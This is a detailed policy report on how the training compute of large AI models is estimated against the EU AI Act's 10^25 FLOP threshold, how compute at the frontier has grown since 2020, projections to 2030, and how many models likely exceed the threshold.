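Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, to apply both methods. It is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters are active. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, notes:

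6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure as the training budget.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours of H100 time. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, so this is equivalent to running all of them for 78 days. The chips achieved between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP/s each, depending on the size of the cluster, according to Lockwood. That is 38% to 43% of the H100's peak speed. With 40% utilisation:

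30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware result is about 16% higher, and attention explains part of the gap. When Erben and colleagues accounted for attention and other architectural details, their estimate rose from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia benchmarking guide gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one training sequence. If each sequence has 8,192 tokens, as in the guide's example, training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to their revised estimate.

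The rest of the gap is probably due to hours when the chips ran below 40% of peak or did something other than pretraining. Hardware failures are unlikely to explain much of it. Although failures occurred about every three hours, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced utilisation by only about 1%. The simple formula and the hardware method would agree exactly if average utilisation had been 35%.

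These results are all well within the Commission's 30% margin and about four times the threshold. Using the wrong number of hours is an easy mistake that causes a larger error. The model card also gives a total of 39.3 million hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1, and using that total in the formula would raise the result to 5.6 × 10^25.

Llama is fairly typical. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that providers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For Llama, this is 4.1 × 10^25. Regulators could also treat a large discrepancy as a sign of possible undercounting. The Commission requires only one method, so a provider with estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 could report the lower one if it considers that figure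 accurate.

Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware method if regulators had to rely on only one, because companies regard chip counts and running times as less sensitive than details of architecture and data. Cloud providers can also help check those figures.

### Number formats

Chips can store numbers at different precisions. Many developers train in 16-bit formats, and some now do part of the work in 8 bits, which uses less memory and lets the chip calculate faster. The H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s applies to the 16-bit format BF16. In the 8-bit format FP8, it is 1,979 trillion, according to Nvidia.

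The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. An 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one, although it takes about half the time. Erben and colleagues support this rule because training at lower precision with the same number of operations changes a model's capability only slightly. The architecture formula does not depend on precision.

The hardware formula depends on the number format used in training, because the peak speed has to match the format. An outsider who assumes 16-bit training when the developer used 8-bit, and leaves utilisation unchanged, will get half the true total. If a run mixes formats and the provider cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the least precise format, which may overstate the total.

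Very low precision is harder to fit into the rule. Some experimental networks use parameters of about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. But they derive that number from the energy the operations use, whereas the Commission's rule is to count operations regardless of their energy use.

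### A model close to the threshold

None of these details affects the legal result for Llama 3.1 405B, but they matter for a model such as Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to 72 billion parameters and about 18 trillion tokens under the architecture formula.

A model of this size would reach 10^25 FLOP if it were pretrained on 23 trillion tokens. It could also reach the threshold without more pretraining data. Suppose the developer gives the model extensive reinforcement learning, which makes up 20% of the total compute, the share that Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1. The total rises to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If the developer also used a model of the same size to write a trillion tokens of private training data, this would add 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and take the total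 to just over 10^25. If the trillion tokens came from a public dataset instead, the model would stay below the threshold.

Now suppose that an outsider knows only that a company trained a model on 5,000 H100s for 60 days. The result depends on what the outsider assumes about utilisation and number format:

| Number format | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | No |
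| 16-bit | 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 16-bit | 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 8-bit | 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

The provider can look up both in its records, but it still has to decide how to treat borderline activities. For a model this close to the threshold, those decisions determine whether the provider must notify the Commission.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed models

Most leading companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Epoch AI maintains a database of estimates. It used several kinds of evidence in its survey of models above 10^25 FLOP, last revised around mid-2025. Where a developer had published the parameter count and dataset size, Epoch AI applied the architecture formula and usually graded the result as high-precision.

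For other models, it estimated training compute from clues about the hardware. It put xAI's Grok-3 at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time, the chips available to the company, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk.

Reported costs can also be used to estimate training compute. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into FLOP. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, for example, $20 million pays for 10 million H100-hours, which is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large from the model's known training cost and the prices of the cloud company Scaleway. This method adds uncertainty about the price to uncertainty about utilisation, and companies rarely specify whether a reported cost includes staff, experiments or failed runs.

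Even a vague statement can be enough to tell whether a model is over the threshold, if the model is far from it. Willison (2025) reproduces a message in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. From similar comments, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, all of it above the EU threshold.

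Some estimates depend on other estimates. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. However, Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because it outperforms Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that amount. The GPT-4 estimate is also imprecise, so we can't tell from either figure whether Inflection-2.5 is over the threshold.

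### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

If there are no usable clues about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates its compute from its performance, a method called imputation. It collects the scores of models with known compute on standard tests, such as the knowledge test MMLU and the science test GPQA. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates scores to training compute, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model whose compute is unknown. The final estimate is the median across all available tests.

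Training methods improve, so a curve based on old models would overestimate the compute of new ones. Epoch AI therefore used only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later release, because it considered even this restriction insufficient.

Epoch AI measured the method's accuracy with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute from the data, fitted the curves to the remaining models, and compared the estimate with the true figure. It also did this for the Llama 3 family as a whole. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

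| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
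| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The method misclassified the two models whose true compute was closest to the threshold, placing both above it when they were below.

The method might put an undisclosed model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, as it did Qwen2.5 72B. If that estimate is off by the average factor of 2.2, the true figure could be as low as 6.8 × 10^24 or as high as 3.3 × 10^25. If it is off by a factor of 5.0, the range is 3.0 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^25. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are equally likely in either direction, there is about a one-in-three chance that such a model is below the threshold. Only an estimate above 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still be over the threshold after being divided by 5.0.

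Epoch AI does not use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their extra inference compute raises their scores. A curve fitted to models that answer directly would therefore overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI judged that o1 was probably above 10^25 because OpenAI had probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a run of that size, but it did not give a number.

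It is also difficult to estimate from outside how much compute was used to train a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that reasoning training for a version of o1 probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. However, the compute used for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months at the time. An estimate based on the number of parameters and pretraining tokens can therefore miss a growing share of the total.

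Video models lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared the quality of their output. Meta had reported slightly less than 10^25 FLOP for its video model Movie Gen. Users preferred videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2, and both companies had more computing power, so Epoch AI concluded that these models were probably above the threshold.

A recent disclosure suggests that outside estimates tend to be too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure includes post-training,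 according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), where a commenter pointed out that "most" allows the largest models to have used more. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, and its upper limit is ten times the EU threshold, so outsiders cannot tell from the disclosure whether any particular Claude model is above 10^25.

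## How fast has the training compute of the largest models grown?

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the training compute of the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Compounded over six years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 4,100, fivefold growth by 15,600 and sixfold growth by 46,700.

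The estimate covers the whole period since 2020 and only the largest models. The record for training compute has risen more slowly since mid-2025, and many of the most capable models use much less compute than the largest ones.

### Which models the estimate covers

Epoch AI tracks more than 3,700 AI models. To measure growth at the frontier, it uses only the language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they were released. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute, and the slope gives the growth per year. Along this line, compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, an increase that takes 5.7 years at fivefold growth a year.

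Many policy documents use an older figure of four to five times a year. It comes from an analysis in which Epoch AI fitted the trend to several groups of models released up to May 2024. The last row of the table is the current estimate.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models of all kinds | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest of any kind | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
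| Ten largest of any kind | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |

The highest rate, 9.5-fold a year, mostly reflects language models catching up with other AI systems. Language models were comparatively small in 2017 and reached the overall frontier around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. Their growth then slowed to about fivefold a year.

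Growth in training compute for the largest models of any kind had slowed earlier, around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers had until then been running small experiments on hardware that could do far more. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. The rate of 4.2 times a year also excludes two versions of AlphaGo, which used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year.

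The old and new figures therefore agree fairly well, and whether the estimate is fourfold or fivefold a year depends largely on which models are counted. Epoch AI later reported that training compute for notable models of all kinds had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and it attributes most of the growth to higher spending. Our World in Data, which charts the same database, put the rate at roughly 4.3-fold a year in December 2026. The fivefold estimate is the relevant one for a law or facility aimed at the most compute-intensive language models.

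### The largest known training runs

The largest known training run as of late 2026 produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI had previously listed as the largest. The table shows the main increases since GPT-3 and leaves out the smaller records between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

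| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Firm: OpenAI's own calculation |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision: estimated from hardware and duration |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Outside estimate from chips, training time and company statements |
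| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Weak: rests largely on vague company statements |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 9.4 × 10^26 | Outside estimate; OpenAI has given a rough number of chips |

The database grades the reliability of its estimates, and any single estimate should be read with caution. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, nine times out of ten a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. An estimate is confident if, for example, the developer has published both the number of chips and the length of the training run. It is at best likely if Epoch AI has to infer it from the size of a data centre or from a reliable but vague remark.

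OpenAI said that Astra was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. Each has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format, about 2.5 times that of an H100. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 10^20 operations per second and would need 109 days to reach the estimated 9.4 × 10^26. In 8-bit format they would need about half as long. Both durations are plausible for a large run, so the estimate is consistent with the companies' statements, but those statements aren't enough to confirm it.

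OpenAI ranked Astra only against its own earlier models. Astra's place above Grok 4 depends on two uncertain estimates that differ by a factor of 1.9. There may also be larger training runs that outsiders have not been able to estimate. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

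According to the hardware formula, multiplying the growth rates of chip numbers, chip speed, utilisation and run length should give the growth rate of total training compute. Epoch AI measured three of these four rates for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at release.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 |
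| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | 3.74 to 4.62 |

The three factors multiply to 3.65, less than the directly measured 4.17. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data, because it knows the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others. For the models with data on all three factors, the product grew 4.27 times a year. Utilisation seems to have added little, growing about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the breakdown.

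Larger clusters account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. These shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where contributions to growth add up. For the five largest models, the share from larger clusters is 48%.

This breakdown starts in 2018 and accounts for growth of about 4.2 times a year. The figures for the fivefold annual growth since 2020 are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5, so the combined speed of the chips in a run would have to grow 3.6 times a year to account for the rest. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts that growth at about 2.4 times a year, which would make total growth only 3.4 times a year (2.4 × 1.4). Missing data may well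 be the reason here too, since developers who disclose the length of a run are not a random selection.

Training costs provide another check on the growth rate. Compute equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Their product is 5.2, very close to the measured rate. The two series cover different years, so the match is partly luck, but they show that most of the growth comes from extra spending and about a quarter from better chip performance per dollar.

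### Has the trend held?

In 2024 Epoch AI tested its growth rates by starting from GPT-3 and calculating how large later record training runs should have been. The first two rows below are from that test, and the last two apply the same calculation to Grok 4 and Astra.

| Model | Expected at 4 times a year | Expected at 5 times a year | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
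| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^27 | 9.4 × 10^26 |

Until mid-2025, the record for training compute stayed between the lines for fourfold and fivefold annual growth. Astra is below both, with about half the compute expected from fourfold growth and an eighth of that expected from fivefold growth. The record rose about 45-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, or roughly threefold a year, but only about 1.7-fold a year from Grok 4 to Astra.

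The dashboard still gives fivefold growth because its fit uses the five largest models at any time and weighs all the years since 2020, so a slowdown in the last year or so barely changes the slope. Growth also looks slower when measured from GPT-3, which was exceptionally large for 2020. The slowdown is uncertain too. If Astra's true compute were three times the estimate, which would be an ordinary error for this kind of figure, it would be back between the lines. Still, the evidence for fivefold growth is considerably stronger for 2020 to mid-2025 than for the period since.

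Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but it probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. There is a good explanation for this pause. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5 and judged it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Astra has now come close to 10^27 FLOP, about 13 months after GPT-5.

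Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to reasoning training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made extra post-training so effective that developers could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model trained with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one that had needed $200 million and $2 million. The exact saving varies by benchmark, and the data on it are limited.

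OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training material and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under competitive pressure to release something soon. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that within a year or so it would no longer be a small part of the total, and further increases would then require larger runs overall. It predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has described Astra as its largest run, which supports this prediction, although growth has not yet returned to its earlier trend.

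### Most Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic, a leading developer, had published very little about its compute before December 2026. That month, Kaplan responded to a chart published by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, showing his company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Kaplan released the equivalent curve for Anthropic and said that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Many used "considerably less", according to the article quoted by backslashN. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that the models below 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier of capabilities.

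The limit of 10^26 FLOP is about five times the compute of GPT-4 and a ninth of the estimated compute of Astra. Even if a 2026 Claude model reached the limit, compute would have grown by a factor of only about 1.5 a year since GPT-4.

McCandlish's remark that outsiders had guessed too high applies to some careful estimates. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov said he had estimated that pretraining the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power and 8-bit training. After the disclosure, he thought half as many chips and 16-bit training were more likely. Each change halves the estimated compute, so his new guess is about a quarter of the old one.

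Anthropic did not name the models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP or say by how much they did. Nesov suspects that they include Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's largest models, and guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first version of Fable 5. He notes that the number format is unclear, which matters for estimating chips from operations, though the EU counts every operation equally. A total under the EU's rules could be higher than Anthropic's own, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

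Training compute is also harder to count when developers build new models on earlier ones. Nesov infers from the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pretraining existing models instead of starting afresh for each release. If so, several versions share most of their compute, and a developer who reported only the latest stage would give a much smaller number than one who reported the cumulative total.

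### How both findings can be true

The fivefold trend tracks the models that use the most compute, which are often not the most capable. Epoch AI had already pointed out this difference in 2025. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Their compute therefore grew at most about 1.55 times a year, almost the same as the ceiling for most Claude models in 2026. Over the same period, compute for the largest runs kept growing about fivefold. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best competing models on benchmarks.

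A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would not be among the five largest models of 2026, so Epoch AI's fit would not include it and its lower figure would not lower the trend. The seven largest models in the database come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google.

They could still cast doubt on it indirectly. If outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, they may have overestimated that of other companies too. If every estimate were twice the true value, the estimated growth rate would still be correct. It would be too high only if outsiders had overestimated compute by a larger factor over time. That is possible for estimates based on benchmark scores, which become too high as training methods improve. The estimates for the largest runs are mostly based on hardware and company statements, so they are less vulnerable to this error.

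Developers are still buying more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, or 1% of what Anthropic spent that quarter. Most of the rest must go to experiments, serving customers and infrastructure for later use. A company can therefore multiply its computing power for years while the training compute of its released models grows slowly. It could also make much larger training runs at short notice if it saw a reason to, which is why Epoch AI thought in 2025 that growth in training compute might resume.

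### Run lengths near their limit

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth, but they cannot keep doing so. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a shorter run that starts later and ends at the same time can use better chips and methods to produce a better model.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast methods and chips improve. If progress makes a day of training g times more valuable each year, and each run keeps the methods and chips it started with, then for a fixed release date a run of L years is worth L × g^(−L). This is greatest when L is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so g is 4.05. Its logarithm is 1.40, so the best L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. By the same formula,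 an 18-month run would be worth about 30% less, despite using the chips for about twice as long.

If training runs keep lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will reach this limit around May 2027. The interval is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If that rate were six times a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run length would be under six months.

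Once runs stop getting longer, growth of 5 times a year would fall to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6. Developers could make up for this by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centres. They can also add newly bought chips partway through a run, which weakens the assumption that a run must finish on its original hardware. Individual record runs may be further below the nine-month limit than the average run. If Astra took the 109 days calculated above, the same chips could have done more than twice as much work by running for the full nine months.

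### Chips, sites and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Frontier training runs cannot grow faster than the world's stock of chips indefinitely, because they would take up a larger share of it each year until they used all of it.

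That point is still far away for any single run. Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about eight times as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026. The constraint is tighter for whole companies, which also need chips for experiments and for a fast-growing number of users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the share was probably still below half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included.

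The leading companies have therefore been able to increase their compute faster than chip production grows, by taking chips that others would have used. If the five developers together already use, say, 40% of the total compute, they can increase their share by a factor of 2.5 at most. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI expects them to reach that limit within a few years unless chip production speeds up.

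Individual sites are also growing more slowly than the training trend. Since August 2024, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about six times the computing power used for Astra. Running at full capacity for as long as Astra's training run, it could complete a run of about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, so existing sites can already support the next increase. Epoch AI expects the next record to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would be growth of only about 2.2 times a year from the present record. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so developers have already had to choose most of the sites they can use before the end of 2028.

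According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the power used for frontier training roughly doubles each year. Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips perform more operations per watt, and because a longer run uses more energy without drawing more power at any moment. The Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle cost $35 billion to build and draws about 1.1 gigawatts for some 700,000 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt is roughly what a million US homes use. If power keeps doubling each year, a one-gigawatt run would grow to 16 gigawatts in four years and would probably have to be split between sites and grids.

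### Money, data and deliberate limits

If training costs keep rising 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, the largest run will cost about $6 billion in 2027 and $257 billion in 2030. In May 2026, the capital spending of the world's AI companies was approaching $1 trillion a year in total. That spending on chips and buildings isn't directly comparable with the cost of a run, because the same equipment serves many runs and many users. But a single run would still take an implausibly large share of the industry's budget well before the end of the decade, unless revenue also grows enormously.

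Training material may also become scarce. Epoch AI mentions the supply of high-quality text for pretraining and of environments used for reinforcement learning. A developer can buy chips much faster than it can build thousands of varied, automatically checked tasks. Without such tasks, extra compute would improve models less, which would weaken the case for buying it.

Developers might also decide to slow down. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures, but he notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would cap compute only indirectly, and the largest permitted run would shrink as better methods let developers reach the same loss with less compute. Anthropic has already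 delayed one large pretraining run until January 2027, according to Nesov.

### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI writes on its dashboard that the trends behind the growth appear "set to continue through 2030". The table starts from Astra's estimated compute in September 2026 and compares a continuation of these trends with two slower rates. Compute would grow 3.6 times a year if runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, and 2.5 times a year if the largest runs grew only as fast as chip sales.

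| Growth per year | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.7 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 5.9 × 10^29 |
| 3.6 times | 3.4 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| 2.5 times | 2.4 × 10^27 | 5.9 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^28 |

The three growth rates give projections for 2027 that differ by only a factor of two, which is less than the uncertainty about Astra's compute. Known plans are consistent with all three. Huang mentioned 400,000 chips for Astra's successor, four times as many as before. If the chips are no faster and OpenAI uses all of them for one run as long as Astra's, that run will use about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's delayed run. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP for the first pretraining run of a 2027 frontier model.

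The fastest projection for 2030, 5.9 × 10^29 FLOP, is 16 times the slowest. A run of that size would need about 66 million H100-equivalents for 8.6 months at 40% utilisation, nearly 18 times the planned capacity of Hyperion. The slowest projection would need about 4 million, close to what Hyperion should have by early 2028. The record for training compute has grown about threefold a year since GPT-4, and chips, sites and budgets all grow more slowly than fivefold a year, so the two lower rows are the safer basis for plans beyond 2028. Even at the lowest rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 3,700 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

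## How many models are over the threshold, and how many will be?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The total is likely to be between 60 and 80 at the end of 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts about 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. These are all outside estimates. Providers must notify the European Commission of such models, but the Commission does not appear to have published a count.

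### The 33 models on Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from leading developers, top-scoring models in benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It reviewed every recent model from seven companies known to have enough chips for a training run of this size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers more briefly.

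To find models from lesser-known developers, it searched the rankings for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese models, it used Chinese rankings and lowered the bar to the scores of models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. This search would miss a large model from an obscure developer if the model performed badly for its size.

| Developer | Country | Models on the list | Marked speculative |
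|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 4 |
| Google | US | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 2 |
| Meta | US | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | US | 2 | 0 |
| Inflection | US | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 0 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | 2 | 0 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | 0 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 0 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 0 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 |

Epoch AI grades nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of the speculative entries it gives no number, only reasons to think the model is above the threshold. All ten speculative entries belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the evidence is weakest for the three companies with the most models on the list.

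Mistral is the only EU developer on the list. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, both with low precision. If the first estimate is 10% too high, Mistral Large is only at the threshold. Six other low-precision estimates are 2.2 × 10^25 or less. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative.

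Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. For some, the range of plausible values includes the threshold. For others, it had too little information for an estimate, but the model ranked high and its developer had the resources for a large run. The video generators Kling and Seedance are among the 22. If all 22 were above the threshold, the total would have been 55. Epoch AI found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model of this size.

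### No later count and no official list

The list does not include Grok 4, GPT-5 or any model from 2026, and Epoch AI has apparently not repeated the search since. Kumar and Manning report four models above 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and cite Epoch AI's figures of 24 at the end of 2024 and 30 in April 2025. The count rose by nine in the first half of 2025, or about 18 a year, and at that rate it would reach 60 at the end of 2026.

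The Commission should have better data. It must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, with allowance for trade secrets, under the AI Act as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The article sets no deadline for publishing the list, and none seems to have been public by early December 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also from the European Commission, describes a year of receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but gives no number of models or notifications.

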